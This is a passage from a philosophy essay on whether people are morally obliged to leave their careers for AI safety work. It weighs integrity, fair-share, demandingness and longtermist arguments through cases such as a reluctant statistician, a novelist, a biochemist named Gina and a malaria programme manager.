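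On this view, whether the statistician's reluctance is a mistake depends on why she opposes the company. It is a mistake if she opposes it only because superintelligent AI might kill everyone, and taking the post would make that less likely. But she may also think it wrong to take part in a project that endangers everyone without their consent. Even if that belief is false, her reluctance doesn't come from misunderstanding her own aims.

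MacAskill's test seems to apply to George as well. George presumably opposes chemical weapons because of what they do to people, and he could delay them by taking the job. By this test his refusal looks like a mistake, although MacAskill has granted that Williams is right about him. MacAskill could reply that George is committed to having no part in such weapons, as well as to there being fewer of them. But that seems true of many people who deeply oppose something, including many campaigners, and if so, MacAskill's exception covers fewer people than he suggests.

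Williams could also accept what MacAskill says about Engels. Engels took the job because he was a communist, so his decision came from his own deepest commitment, not from a calculation that overrode it. His example shows that people can take compromising jobs with their integrity intact, but not that someone who can't bring herself to do so lacks integrity.

MacAskill also considers the danger that a person in a job she finds repellent may burn out or gradually adopt her colleagues' opinions. He suggests that people who earn money in order to give it away announce their intentions publicly or even sign a legally binding deed. The statistician could write down what would make her resign and give the list to a friend. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard might find this troubling. The encyclopedia article on integrity describes her discussion of a Russian nobleman who plans to make a fortune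 and give it away, but expects to become selfish as he ages. He asks his wife to make sure the money goes to the needy even if he later protests. Korsgaard thinks he is treating his future self as a stranger. If the statistician expects to need that kind of promise, she has some reason to think the job would change her in a way she now rejects.

Even if MacAskill is right about all this, it doesn't follow that she must take the job, since he allows that integrity may keep some careers from being obligatory.

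### A novelist asked to stop writing

Suppose a novelist of fifty has written every morning for twenty-five years. A friend tells her that she could explain the dangers of AI to the public far better than the people who do it now, and that she ought to give up fiction and join them. The novelist agrees that the work is valuable and would not be ashamed to do it, but it would leave her no time for novels.

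| | George | The statistician | The novelist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the job involve something the person opposes? | Yes | Partly | No |
| Would it mean giving up work at the centre of the person's life? | No | Perhaps her campaign | Yes |
| Would someone worse probably fill the post? | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| Would the person be worse off in the job, apart from feelings about it? | No | No | Yes |

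The statistician's case is clearly closer to George's than the novelist's is. If we are specially responsible for what we do ourselves, the statistician has a reason to refuse, but the novelist doesn't, because she would do nothing wrong in her new job. If a career adviser's request to a novelist or a teacher reminds us of George, it is probably because they, like George, could say "this isn't who I am".

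Still, Williams's objection covers the novelist, because he includes a career, and even "one's own genius", among the things a person can be committed to. A morality that required her to stop writing whenever that would do more good overall would treat the centre of her life as dispensable.

In her case, this objection is easily confused with one about sacrifice, because she would also lose something she loves. If a drug could make her enjoy the new job as much as writing fiction, most of the sacrifice would disappear. If she still objected because she would no longer be living the life she had made for herself, her objection would be about integrity.

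But a person can give up an important commitment without losing her integrity. The encyclopedia article mentions Victoria Davion's view that people can keep their integrity even when they change radically. If the novelist stopped writing because she had come to care more about preventing a catastrophe than about her next book, she would be acting on what now mattered most to her. Or she could change gradually, as Lange suggests, and write about AI on Sundays.

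### Loving something and being ready to give it up

Some consequentialists deny that they have to treat their commitments as Williams describes. Railton's *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984) compares two husbands. John looks after his wife because he thinks people should help where they are especially well placed to do so, and he knows her needs better than anyone, a reason she might be hurt to hear. Juan looks after his wife because he loves her, but he can also justify it if a friend asks about other people who need him more. He thinks the world is better when people can have close relationships, and that those who try to save the world by themselves burn out.

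Juan doesn't calculate before he does something for his wife, but he would try to live differently if he thought his life was morally indefensible. Railton calls someone like him a sophisticated consequentialist. Such a person aims to live the life that does the most good, and knows he will often do more good when he isn't thinking about it. A tennis player who is obsessed with winning may play better once he learns to love the game for itself. He still wants to win, and would go back to his old approach if he began to lose, but his love of the game is real.

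The novelist could be like Juan. She writes because she loves writing, but would stop if she became convinced she couldn't defend it. Railton doesn't think this makes her commitment fake. If only commitments that override everything else were real, nobody could be truly committed to both a spouse and a child, because the two can conflict.

Railton also gives a reason for examining even the deepest commitments. People often form them when young, in a particular family and social class, and someone who never questions them isn't fully in charge of her own life. A commitment also doesn't deserve protection just because it is deep. Railton says that women's demands for equality disrupted the central projects of many men, but that this wasn't a good reason for women to wait.

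The protection Railton offers is limited, however. Suppose Juan and his wife live apart during the week and she sounds depressed, so he pays for an extra trip to see her. He could have sent the money to Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village, which would have done more good. Railton says that Juan acts wrongly by making the trip, but from a character he ought to have. If he were the kind of man who stayed at home and sent the cheque, he might become cynical and do less good over his life.

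The novelist is harder to defend in this way. Juan's trip is one of thousands of things he does out of devotion, and he would lose a lot by stopping to calculate each time. People make career decisions only a few times, usually over months. Railton thinks we should give more thought to more important decisions, so a sophisticated consequentialist would calculate when choosing a career. If the calculation favoured AI safety by a wide margin, Railton's theory would imply that the novelist acts wrongly by staying in her career.

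But Railton distinguishes calling an act wrong from saying that people should blame the person who does it. Carbonell ties duty to blame, so someone could agree with Railton that the novelist acts wrongly by continuing to write, yet deny that she has a duty, in Carbonell's sense, to stop.

Williams could answer that the novelist's writing is still dispensable if she keeps it only as long as the calculation allows. As Venkatesh interprets him, you regard a project as dispensable if you treat giving it up as a real option, and people with serious commitments don't treat every alternative as open. But Venkatesh points out that there are limits to refusing, since it would be fanatical to carry on with your project if Satan threatened humanity with untold suffering unless you gave it up.

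So Williams and Railton may disagree mainly about how often a person should be prepared to think about giving up a commitment. A man can be completely devoted to his wife even if he would leave her if she turned out to be a murderer, but he probably isn't if he reviews the marriage every month. Similarly, a novelist can be completely devoted to writing if she would stop only in an extreme emergency, but she starts to resemble the man who reviews his marriage if she has to ask herself every year whether this is the emergency.

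### When the world is to blame for the demand

Ashford (2000) argues in *Utilitarianism, Integrity, and Partiality* that, in the world as it is, the kind of integrity worth having commits us to heavy demands instead of protecting us from them. She thinks any plausible account of our duties, including Williams's own, has this result. As Venkatesh explains her reply, any believable morality will require people to set aside their commitments in an emergency. Extreme poverty alongside great wealth makes emergencies common, so it isn't unreasonable for utilitarians to ask for a lot.

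Ashford doesn't deny that this damages people's lives. She thinks the conflict between our duties and our personal projects is real and that nobody can resolve it at present. She also thinks utilitarians are right to admit how far it compromises our integrity. But she argues that people could in practice create a world where the conflict was no longer serious.

The same reply could apply to AI. If a catastrophe may be only a year or two away, and people like the novelist can help prevent it, then morality demands a lot of her because her situation is severe, and a less demanding moral theory wouldn't remove the danger.

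Williams can accept a good deal of this. In the essay that introduces George, he also describes Jim, a botanist who arrives in a South American town as soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to release nineteen of them if Jim will shoot one, but all twenty will die if Jim refuses. The villagers are begging him to accept. Williams supposes that the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should do it, even though killing is at least as repugnant to Jim as weapons research is to George. So Williams thinks commitments can be outweighed, but he objects to the idea that Jim could reach the right answer just by comparing one death with twenty. Venkatesh is sympathetic to Ashford but thinks she leaves this part of the objection unanswered.

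Another possible reply is that emergencies are special because particular people need rescuing right now. *Consequentialism, integrity and demandingness*, which discusses Ashford's argument, argues against moving from duties of immediate rescue to a very demanding duty to help humanity in general. If that is right, accepting that Jim must act does not commit us to concluding that the novelist must change careers.

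The danger from AI falls somewhere between the two. Williams thought Jim's case raised the question of how much it matters that the people at risk are actual and present, rather than hypothetical, in the future or elsewhere. A catastrophe in 2028 would kill people who are alive now, including the novelist's neighbours and pupils at the local school, while most victims of one in 2090 haven't been born yet. A shorter timeline therefore makes her situation more like Jim's. But Jim knows that he will save nineteen people, and nobody else has received the captain's offer. On the earlier assumptions, one more person working on AI safety has at best a few chances in ten million of preventing a catastrophe. The stakes may be those of an emergency, but the novelist can't do much about them by herself, so Ashford's reply is less convincing for her than it would be for Jim.

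### The comparison with wartime

A threat expected within a few years might justify a temporary demand to change careers, as a war does. Britain and the United States conscripted millions of people in the Second World War, including some who would rather have kept teaching or writing. Most people now think those who fought Nazi Germany had to put their own plans aside for a while, however much the plans meant to them.

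Rodriguez's request for a single year threatens a person's integrity much less than a request to give up their work for good. The novelist can put her manuscript aside for a year and still be a novelist, just as many soldiers went back to their old work. The teacher could return to the classroom, though not to the same pupils.

Limiting the job to one year hardly helps George, because he would still spend that year working on chemical weapons, the thing he most opposes. The same is true of the statistician, to the extent that she would be helping the company build superintelligent AI.

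Wartime practice reflects this difference. Both countries let many conscientious objectors avoid fighting, often on condition that they did other useful work. In 1944 some American objectors volunteered to go hungry in a University of Minnesota experiment on how to treat starvation. A man who simply preferred to finish his novel could not expect such an exemption. For AI, this suggests that the statistician may refuse to join the company, but that in a serious enough emergency she might still have to do something else, such as work for a regulator. The novelist would have less of an excuse than George or the statistician, even though she would be giving up more.

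But the comparison with conscription is imperfect. A government that conscripts people spreads the burden by law, exempts some people in essential jobs, and usually knows whether there is a war. The novelist has only her own judgement and what she heard on a podcast to go on. She might reasonably think that she should do a lot if her government called her up, and still doubt that she has to enlist on her own.

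### If the emergency does not end

How long the emergency will last matters a good deal. Suppose it has a one in three chance of ending each year, perhaps because governments agree on a treaty or researchers learn how to control advanced AI. If we leave aside the possibility that it ends in disaster, it would last three years on average, with about a 13 percent chance of lasting more than five. If the yearly chance were only one in ten, it would last ten years on average, with a 59 percent chance of lasting more than five. The novelist might agree to give up one year and end up giving up ten, by which time she would be sixty.

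She could protect herself by deciding beforehand what would free her to leave. It might be a date, or evidence such as a year in which AI improved much more slowly than forecasters expected. Without such a condition, anyone who wants her to stay can sincerely repeat the request every year.

Ashford's view seems to imply that people remain under heavy moral demands throughout a long emergency. She was writing about poverty, which had already lasted for generations, and she thought the conflict would ease only when the world improved. Her view is consistent, but such an emergency is no longer like wartime. We accept that a war can interrupt people's lives because we expect them to get their lives back afterwards. Someone whose interruption lasts a whole career can't take comfort in that expectation, and has in effect given up the commitment.

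Railton offers a better way to think about a long emergency. In a society with no organised disaster relief, he says, people all over the country may have to drop what they are doing to help when disaster strikes. Once there is a properly funded relief service, they probably shouldn't rush in, because they would get in the way of trained people. He concludes that consequentialists should usually put more effort into changing social and political arrangements than into trying to save the world as individuals. He adds that people can't bring about such changes unless their lives are "psychologically supportable" in the meantime.

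If the danger from AI lasts for decades, governments could employ inspectors and universities could train them, as they do for nuclear power. The novelist would have good reason to vote for such a system and to pay her share of the taxes for it. She might even have to campaign for it, but she could do all of this while writing novels. It would be harder to argue that she must do the inspectors' work herself.

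## Gina, the biochemist with two job offers

The novelist who votes for a system of AI inspectors and pays taxes to fund it carries a small part of everyone's shared burden. Cholbi thinks that what people owe the world through their work is similarly limited. His example is Gina, who is about to finish a master's degree in biochemistry and has two job offers.

One of Gina's offers is from a university, where she would do basic research in immunology. She enjoys laboratory work, and the research might eventually lead to treatments for diseases that are unpleasant but not fatal. The other offer is from ChemStart, a company with a new drug that helps premature babies fight infections without antibiotics. The drug could prolong the lives of hundreds of children a year. ChemStart has already invented it, so Gina wouldn't do research there. Its managers liked how she spoke at her interview and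 want her to lobby officials to approve the drug.

The view Cholbi calls maximalist requires people to choose the careers and jobs that do the most good, so it apparently requires Gina to go to ChemStart. Cholbi thinks it would be admirable for her to go there, but also permissible for her to choose the university.

### Why she may turn down the lobbying job

Cholbi's first argument is that the demand would never end. Suppose Gina gets the drug approved and hopes to return to research. By then ChemStart or a competitor will probably have another life-saving drug, and the maximalist will want her to lobby for that one too. Cholbi says Gina could reasonably refuse at some point.

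This shows that she needn't accept every such job, but not that she may refuse the first. On Cullity's aggregative approach, she could lobby for three years and then say she had done enough. Cholbi grants that it might be reasonable to require her to take the job if she would have to set her interests aside only once. His argument is therefore weaker against a request with a fixed end, such as Rodriguez's request for one year, if it really does end there.

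He also argues that ChemStart doesn't need Gina in particular. She can think of several classmates who could lobby just as well, so she may object to having to do it herself. But if they could, it's hard to see why a maximalist would send her to ChemStart. A classmate would get the drug approved just as quickly, and Gina would do more good at the university. So her replaceability gives her no complaint against the maximalist view, which would let her take the job she wants.

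The argument also fails if Gina would do the job better than her classmates. Suppose the drug would save 300 children a year and she could get it approved a month sooner than anyone else. About 25 more children would then survive if she took the job, and she would have to rely on the argument about endless demands to justify declining it. A good candidate for an AI safety post that has been empty for months is in the same position.

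### Careers and marriages

Cholbi also defends people's freedom by comparison with Truman, who needn't marry Stella however many people the marriage would please. He calls the choice of a spouse or a career "identity-based", because it partly settles who a person will become. He thinks it unfair to demand that people make such choices for the good of the world.

In Cholbi's story, marrying Stella would be devastating for Truman. But surely he still needn't marry her even if he would be about as happy with her as without her. This suggests that his freedom to refuse doesn't depend on how much he would lose, which supports Cholbi and fits Pummer's verdict about the musician.

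The comparison is weaker when lives are at stake. If Truman refuses, Stella and her family will be miserable, but nobody will die. If a prince could end a war by marrying a princess, many people would think it wrong of him to refuse because he was merely fond of her. Gina's choice is more like the prince's than Truman's.

Marriage is also more intimate than work. Britain conscripted young men into coal mines during the Second World War, and many people thought this harsh but defensible. A court later called the Khmer Rouge's forced marriages in Cambodia a crime against humanity. Truman seems to be protected partly because nobody should have to share a home and a bed with someone for the public good, and an office job doesn't require that kind of intimacy.

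Even if the comparison were perfect, it would only show, like Life Path Freedom, that people needn't choose the *best* career.

Cholbi allows less freedom in choosing jobs than in choosing careers, and he treats Gina's decision as a choice between jobs. But lobbying officials is very different work from running experiments. If ChemStart is offering her another career, she can refuse on grounds of identity alone, and her case doesn't test what people owe when they choose jobs. A better test would be a choice between two laboratories offering her the same work for the same pay, one studying hay fever and the other studying infections in premature babies. Cholbi would apparently let her choose hay fever, as long as that research was useful enough. Many people will find this harder to accept, because she would lose nothing by helping the babies.

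### What each person would owe if everyone helped

Cholbi thinks that people have a duty together to improve the world, and that a person's career is useful enough if it does her fair share, which is the part that would fall to her if everyone did theirs. He thinks Gina would do her fair share at the university, assuming that the research leads to promising treatments.

He takes the idea from the philosopher Liam Murphy, who thinks that the usual complaint about utilitarianism, that it demands too much, is little more than a defence of the way things are. Murphy objects instead that it makes unfair demands on the people who obey it while most others don't. *Give Till It Hurts?* quotes him as writing, "Surely I should only have to do my own fair share." His principle is that morality shouldn't demand more of a person because other people do less than they ought to.

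DiGiovanni (2012), in *Against Collective Consequentialism*, sets out how to apply it in three steps:

1. Imagine a world in which everyone does as much good as they can.
2. Work out roughly how well off you would be in that world.
3. In the actual world, do whatever helps people most without leaving you worse off than that.

Suppose ten people could complete a rescue with 100 hours of work, so each owes ten hours. If five refuse, a consequentialist will tell the other five to work twenty hours each. Under Murphy's principle, they still owe only ten hours each, even though that leaves half the work undone.

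The principle limits how much you must sacrifice, but it doesn't require you to act as if everyone else were helping. Suppose a patient needs two doses of a drug, one from you and one from me, and a single dose would only make him sick. If you keep yours, I shouldn't give him mine. I should instead make an equal sacrifice where it will help.

Murphy hesitates to call it unfair, in the ordinary sense, to ask people to do more than their share, because a consequentialist makes the same demand of everyone. Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, replies with the example of a prison warden who promises a prisoner extra food for a month of extra work, and then insists on a second month. The warden can't defend himself by saying that he treats all the prisoners this way. Horton concludes that a demand can be unfair even when everyone faces it, and that people who have done their share have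 a real complaint when asked to do more.

But the people who need help have a complaint as well. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell points out in his blog post *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008) that when some people refuse to help, either the others must do a bit more than they should have had to, or the victims will suffer far more than they should have had to. He can't see how the second outcome could be fairer. *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* (Finley, 2023) suggests that the unfairness comes from the people who refuse, who wrong both the victims and whoever has to do the extra work. On this view, the helpers should direct their complaint at the people who refused, and it doesn't excuse them from helping.

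### Two drowning children

The standard objection to Murphy is a variation on Singer's pond. In Horton's version, Jane and John come across two drowning children, and each could save one with little sacrifice. John refuses. Jane saves one child and could easily save the other. Murphy's principle implies that she doesn't have to save the second child, because she would have saved only one if John had done his part. Horton reports that Murphy accepts this conclusion.

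DiGiovanni notes that the principle isn't always so harsh. If Jane ruined her shoes saving the first child and would lose nothing more by saving the second, she would be no worse off than if John had helped, so she must save both. But if the second rescue would also ruin her watch, the principle allows her to let the second child drown.

Someone could defend Murphy by saying that Jane would be callous to leave but wouldn't be doing anything wrong. This is hard to reconcile with Carbonell's link between duty and blame, since nearly everyone would blame Jane.

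Several philosophers have tried to keep something of the fair-share idea without this result. Horton treats unfairness as a consideration that gets stronger as the extra sacrifice grows. The child's life easily outweighs it when the extra sacrifice is a watch, but it may be decisive when the sacrifice is very large, even if the benefit to others is still great. L. J. Cohen, who defended fair shares before Murphy, thought people should sometimes do a bit more than their share but shouldn't accept an open-ended commitment to do so, according to notes for Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019).

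In *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, David Miller distinguishes duties of justice from humanitarian duties. He imagines a lifeguard who insists on finishing his sandwich while a swimmer is drowning. The lifeguard has a duty of justice to go, and you, as a bystander, may force him to. If you go in his place, you act on a humanitarian duty. You would be at fault for not going, but in general nobody may force you, and the swimmer can't claim that you wronged him. Miller thinks Jane is in the same position after John refuses.

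Horton's version seems the most useful for careers, because it explains why Jane must sacrifice her watch without implying that the engineer must sacrifice her house. But it doesn't settle her case, because she would lose much more than a watch and, on the earlier assumptions, could expect to save 24 or even 2,400 people rather than one.

### An equal share of the work on AI

Suppose that preventing an AI catastrophe would take 10 million working years, and that a billion adults could share the work equally. Each of them would owe under four days, a hundredth of Rodriguez's one year. These numbers are invented, but they show how far equal shares are from what career advisers ask for.

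Doing all the work would take 10,000 people a thousand years each. If they did only their equal shares, they would together contribute 100 working years, one part in 100,000 of what is needed, and could then return to their old jobs with a clear conscience.

It is also unclear what counts as everyone doing their part. A reader of Chappell's post raised the case of German citizens during the Holocaust. If everyone had done what they ought to, Hitler would have given up his plans and nobody else would have had to sacrifice anything. Murphy's principle therefore seems to imply that ordinary Germans had no duty to sacrifice anything, which few people believe. Similarly, if everyone at the AI companies did what they ought to, they presumably wouldn't build anything they couldn't control, and most of the 10 million working years would be unnecessary.

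A defender of fair shares can avoid this by taking the companies' behaviour as given and asking what each helper would owe if all the other helpers did their part. But the defender then concedes that some people's wrongdoing can increase what others owe, and has to explain why a company's recklessness can increase the engineer's share when a billion people's failure to help can't.

### When few people have the skills

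The calculation also assumes that everyone's working hours are equally useful. Each person's share is a hundredth of a working year, or about 20 hours, but the preparation that 80,000 Hours staff had in mind would alone take about 100 hours.

Suppose instead that one million of the 10 million working years need special skills, and that only 200,000 people have those skills or could learn them. Each of them would owe five years, even if everyone else did their part. Finley and Miller both accept that fair shares can be unequal in this way. If three children are drowning and you can save two as easily as I can save one, you should save two.

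But the engineer can't move into AI safety easily, which matters because Murphy's principle limits sacrifice, not hours of work. If everyone did their part, other people would reduce her sacrifice by compensating her. If each of the 200,000 specialists lost $50,000 a year, as she would, compensating all of them would cost $10 billion a year, or $10 from each of a billion adults. With that compensation, she would work in AI safety for five years on her present salary.

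So on Murphy's principle she may refuse the non-profit's present offer, because it would leave her far worse off than she would be if everyone did their share. If the non-profit matched her salary, she could no longer refuse because of the pay. She could still object to the move, since other people can't take on the burden of changing schools for her children.

Cholbi also says that fair shares needn't be equal. He thinks people probably owe more if they have benefited from just social arrangements, have had happy and prosperous lives, or have many professional opportunities. People whom society has treated unjustly probably owe less. He warns that some of his readers may owe more than they expect.

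The engineer is well off and could work in many places, so her share is larger than average. But Cholbi doesn't say how much larger, and doubts that anyone can estimate a share precisely. A share of four days would have to be about 100 times larger to fill a year, and about 4,000 times larger to fill a forty-year career. Her prosperity might make her share ten times larger, but hardly 4,000 times. Whether a rare skill creates a duty of its own is a separate question.

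A better way to reach one year is to count other problems. Cholbi's fair share is a share of improving the world in general, not just of reducing the risk from AI. If there were a hundred problems of this size, each adult would owe a hundredth of a year to each, or one year in total. It would be silly for everyone to spend a few days on every problem, so the engineer could spend her whole year on AI while a nurse spent hers on malaria. Fair shares might then support something close to what Rodriguez asks, although the engineer could just as well spend her year on a different problem.

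### Other ways to do one's share

Cholbi doesn't think people must do their share of good through their jobs. He says they should volunteer or give to charity instead, since many of them won't get a job that does enough good. At $150,000 a year, the engineer earns about $1,500 in 20 hours. If she owed a full year's work and spread it over a forty-year career, she could give 2.5 percent of her salary, though perhaps not to AI safety, which may be short of people rather than money.

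Cholbi doesn't discuss political action, but it is easier to divide equally than technical work, because a legislator who counts letters gives Gina's about the same weight as anyone else's. Twenty hours is enough to learn about a bill and write to the people voting on it. If too few others join for the campaign to succeed, Gina is in the same position as the person with a single dose of the drug, and should spend her hours on something else.

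But Gina can't excuse herself merely because her letter wouldn't be decisive. Finley imagines six drowning children and three swimmers who can each save two easily and three at most. Two of the swimmers do nothing, and the third saves three. Each idle swimmer could say that his help would have made no difference to her, since he and she would each have had to save three children. Finley still thinks they both treated her unfairly. He relies on Alvin Goldman's account of voting, on which everyone who votes for the winner helps to cause the victory, even though no single vote decides it.

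Perhaps the engineer has already done her share by writing billing software. The philosopher Jason Brennan argues that most people with ordinary jobs act beneficently just by doing them, and so fulfil some of their duty to help others, and perhaps all of it. His argument is roughly as follows:

1. An act is beneficent if it can be expected to help other people, whatever the motive and whether or not it involves a sacrifice.
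2. In a competitive market, customers pay for something only if they value it more than the money, so a business normally makes a profit by creating value for others.
3. Someone who earns $2 million over a lifetime of productive work has therefore usually done more than $2 million worth of good.

To support the first step, Brennan imagines a genie who will help others on your behalf. The genie can give $100 to a charity that does $120 of good with it, volunteer for an hour and do $120 of good, or work an hour in a factory and do $150 of good. If you care only about helping, you should send him to the factory.

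Brennan allows for exceptions, such as businesses that harm people who aren't their customers. This exception matters here because an AI company's customers may like a product that endangers everyone else. He also agrees that donating to a good malaria charity often does far more good than making an ordinary purchase. He doesn't say how demanding the duty to help is, so he can't say whether the engineer has done enough.

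Chappell accepts that ordinary work may do a lot of good, and that doing more good by accident is better than doing less on purpose. But he thinks we ought to do at least as much good as we can without an undue burden. Someone who has only done what suited her hasn't yet taken on any burden for the sake of others, so she can hardly object to a duty to do a little more.

The disagreement is largely about whether to measure a person's share by the good she does or by what she gives up. If the measure is the good she does, Gina may have done her share at the university even though she loves the work, and Brennan could say the same of a plumber. Cholbi seems to measure shares this way. But he takes his principle from Murphy, who sets the limit by how much worse off a person must become. By that measure, Gina hasn't started on her share, because she has given up nothing.

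Chappell's argument is stronger. Brennan describes a superhero who has saved half the universe and, on his day off, finds a toddler drowning in front of him. Brennan admits that it seems bizarre to say the superhero may walk past. If saving half the universe doesn't excuse the superhero from an easy rescue, writing good billing software doesn't excuse the engineer from giving $1,500 or spending a few evenings on a campaign.

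Chappell's reply doesn't show that Gina must change jobs, because he also limits what morality can require. His limit is roughly the effort it would take for a particular person to be decent. A few evenings are well within that limit for most people, but moving two children to a new town on two thirds of the pay may not be.

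## A global health worker asked to move to AI safety

Some of the people Rodriguez asks to leave their work are already saving children's lives, so Chappell's complaint about people who have only done what suited them doesn't fit everyone she addresses. Rodriguez says she is asking these people because they are exactly the kind AI safety needs.

Suppose one of them manages a malaria programme that gives out insecticide-treated bed nets in two rural provinces. For eleven years she has earned about half as much as her friends from university, and she gives away a tenth of her income. A group that campaigns for AI laws offers her a job running its operations. The job pays slightly more and would let her live nearer her parents. She is as worried about AI as the engineer is.

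Unlike the engineer, the manager can't object that moving would be too great a sacrifice, because she would be better off. If anyone loses by her move, it will be the children her programme would have protected, so the dispute is about which strangers she must help.

### Whether she has done enough already

On most views that limit beneficence, she has already done enough. Her eleven years of work count toward what she owes on Cullity's aggregative approach, and she long ago did more than the fair share that Murphy requires. On either view, she could probably retire without doing wrong. It would be strange if she were free to retire but not to go on saving children.

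There is an argument for the strange conclusion, though. Suppose a house is on fire and you would be badly burned if you went in. You are allowed to stay outside. But if you do go in, and could carry out two children as easily as one, it seems wrong to carry out only one. So perhaps a person can have no duty to make a sacrifice but still have a duty, if she makes it, to do so where it helps most. The manager intends to spend next year working for low pay to help strangers. If she would save more of them in AI safety without sacrificing more herself, staying in global health resembles carrying out only one child.

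The manager's case only partly resembles the rescuer's. The rescuer can see both children and could save both, whereas the manager would have to leave one group of people to help another, relying on an estimate. She would also give up an eleven-year-old project, which Lange thinks she has some reason to keep. The argument would apply much better if another malaria charity offered her the same job in a province with twice as many deaths.

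Rodriguez says that her community has always gone where it could do the most good, which used to mean vaccines and malaria and now means AI. If the manager follows that rule, she will have to change careers whenever a different cause ranks highest. Someone who starts over every few years may never get very good at anything, so before the manager moves, she should at least want strong evidence that she would do much more good in the new field.

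### If the far future counts fully

In *Moral demands and the far future*, Mogensen argues that philosophers who debate how much utilitarianism demands have mostly been thinking about the wrong strangers. They assume that it tells rich people to help the poor. He thinks it would usually tell them to do something else:

1. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, with at least a billion people alive at any time, at least 10 million billion people (10¹⁶) could live in the future.
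2. If everyone's welfare counts equally, whenever they live, almost all the value at stake in our choices depends on how things go for those people.
3. We can do things that have some chance of affecting them, such as making human extinction less likely.
4. It would be a striking coincidence if the best way to help today's poor were also the best way to improve the far future.
5. So, for a utilitarian, duties to improve the far future override any duty to help people who are badly off now.

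Mogensen cites a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving 100 million lives (10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶), far more than any malaria programme saves.

Mogensen argues that this doesn't depend on counting every extra happy life as a gain. Suppose only average welfare matters, a trillion people will ever live, and each will have a welfare of 10, except that an illness will reduce the welfare of a thousand of the first 100 billion to zero. You could cure them all, or take a slightly better than one in ten million chance of making everyone born later 1 percent better off. The second option raises expected average welfare more.

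On another view, creating happy lives is neutral and creating miserable ones is bad. The future still outweighs the present on this view. At the current American rate of 1 in 320,000 births, more than 30 billion future children would have infantile Tay-Sachs disease. Mogensen gives life with this disease as an example of a life not worth living.

But the manager would have reason to take different jobs under these views. Someone who adds up everyone's welfare has most reason to prevent extinction. Someone who thinks only miserable lives matter would try to reduce future suffering, and might regret a longer future because it would contain more suffering. So caring about the far future is a reason to work on AI safety only on some views about what makes the future good.

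### Three replies that stop working

Ashford and Railton say that morality demands so much because the world is in such a bad state. Mogensen replies with a simple model that economists use to work out how much each generation should save. Everyone within a generation is equally well off, and there is no emergency. The best share of output to save is roughly

(r − δ) / (ηr)

where r is the return on savings, δ is the chance of extinction in each period, and η measures how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer. If r is 4 percent, δ is 0.1 percent and η is 1, people should save 97.5 percent. The model leaves out a great deal, and some economists say it misleads for that reason, but a more realistic version still gave up to 50 percent. A utilitarian's duties could therefore be crushing in a world without any malaria.

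Mogensen thinks that fair shares don't help much either. Murphy measures a fair share by how well off a person would be if everyone, including later generations, did their part from now on. If those generations will also be careful, humanity's future is likely to be longer and better, so protecting it now matters more. This argument is convincing about saving, since people could nearly always save a bit more, but less convincing about AI safety. If the field needs only a limited amount of work, a billion helpers could finish it in a few days each, however valuable the future is.

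The third reply concerns the people the manager would stop helping. Some utilitarians say that milder moral theories are mild only to the rich, because they let the poor die of diseases that others could cheaply prevent. Mogensen points out that utilitarians can't say this if they think the rich should help the far future instead, because they would then be telling the rich to let the poor die. They also can't easily say that a milder theory burdens future people. Almost anything that changes the far future also changes who is born, so most of those people would not have existed if we had acted differently. Without this reply, Mogensen is inclined to find utilitarianism less plausible overall, though he accepts that others will disagree.

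### From what is best to what she ought to do

The manager needn't be a utilitarian. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, try to reach a similar duty without assuming that she is. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a chief moral priority now. In its strong form, those effects are the most important feature of what we do. Greaves and MacAskill first argue that the best options in today's most important decisions are the ones that are best for the far future. Then they argue that people ought to choose them:

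1. When a very great deal is at stake, no serious moral prohibition stands in the way, and a person's own sacrifice is comparatively minor, she ought to choose an option that is close to the best.
2. The most important decisions people face today meet these conditions.
3. So in those decisions, people ought to choose an option that is close to the best.

They think this is clearest when people choose careers or decide where to give money they have already set aside for others. They say changing careers might involve some sacrifice, but not the kind that could excuse someone from doing it no matter how much was at stake. The manager's sacrifice is obviously minor, while the engineer can dispute whether hers is. So the argument applies more strongly to the manager, who has spent eleven years helping strangers, than to someone comfortable who has never helped anyone.

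An earlier draft suggested, in a case similar to hers, that someone called Adam might do more good by training as an AI safety researcher than as a development economist. The critic vmasrani quotes the passage in *Against longtermism* and fears that people could use such reasoning to take money from any charitable cause just by adjusting the numbers.

Some philosophers deny that tiny chances of helping each of a huge number of people can add up to a duty. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could expect to make only a tiny difference to any particular person, yet may well have had a duty to fight. They concede in a footnote that he wasn't giving up a chance to save many identified people. A nurse who left a full ward would be giving up that chance. The manager is somewhere between the two, because she will very probably save some children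 but will never know which ones.

*In defense of stakes sensitivity* supports the first premise, but adds that a reason can be decisive even if we don't call the act a duty. Someone who takes this view could tell the manager that she really should go without thinking her blameworthy if she stays.

### Hiroko's two possible children

Mogensen accepts the claim about what is best but doubts that a duty follows. His first objection, in *Staking Our Future* (2019), uses a well-known example in which Jones is stuck under electrical equipment at a television station and getting painful shocks. The station is broadcasting a World Cup match with an hour left, and you would have to interrupt the broadcast to free him before the match ends. Many people think you should free him however many viewers are enjoying the match. But if small pleasures add up, a large enough audience would make it better to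 leave him there. So an enormous amount of value can be at stake without creating a duty to choose what is best.

His main objection is about people who don't exist yet. Hiroko has an infection. If she conceives now, her child will be blind. If she waits a year, she will have a different child, who can see. Mogensen assumes for the example that blindness makes a life go less well, and he agrees that it would be better to wait. But he doubts that she has to:

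- If Hiroko could have only the blind child or no child, she could have the blind child.
- If she could have only the sighted child or no child, she could have no child.
- So it is hard to explain why she may not have the blind child instead of the sighted one. No one is worse off for it, since the blind child would not otherwise have existed.

Many people still think she must wait. Mogensen doesn't claim to have proved them wrong, only that they should explain their view. But if she may choose the blind child once, she could presumably make the same choice repeatedly, and the lost value would grow without limit even though she never acted wrongly.

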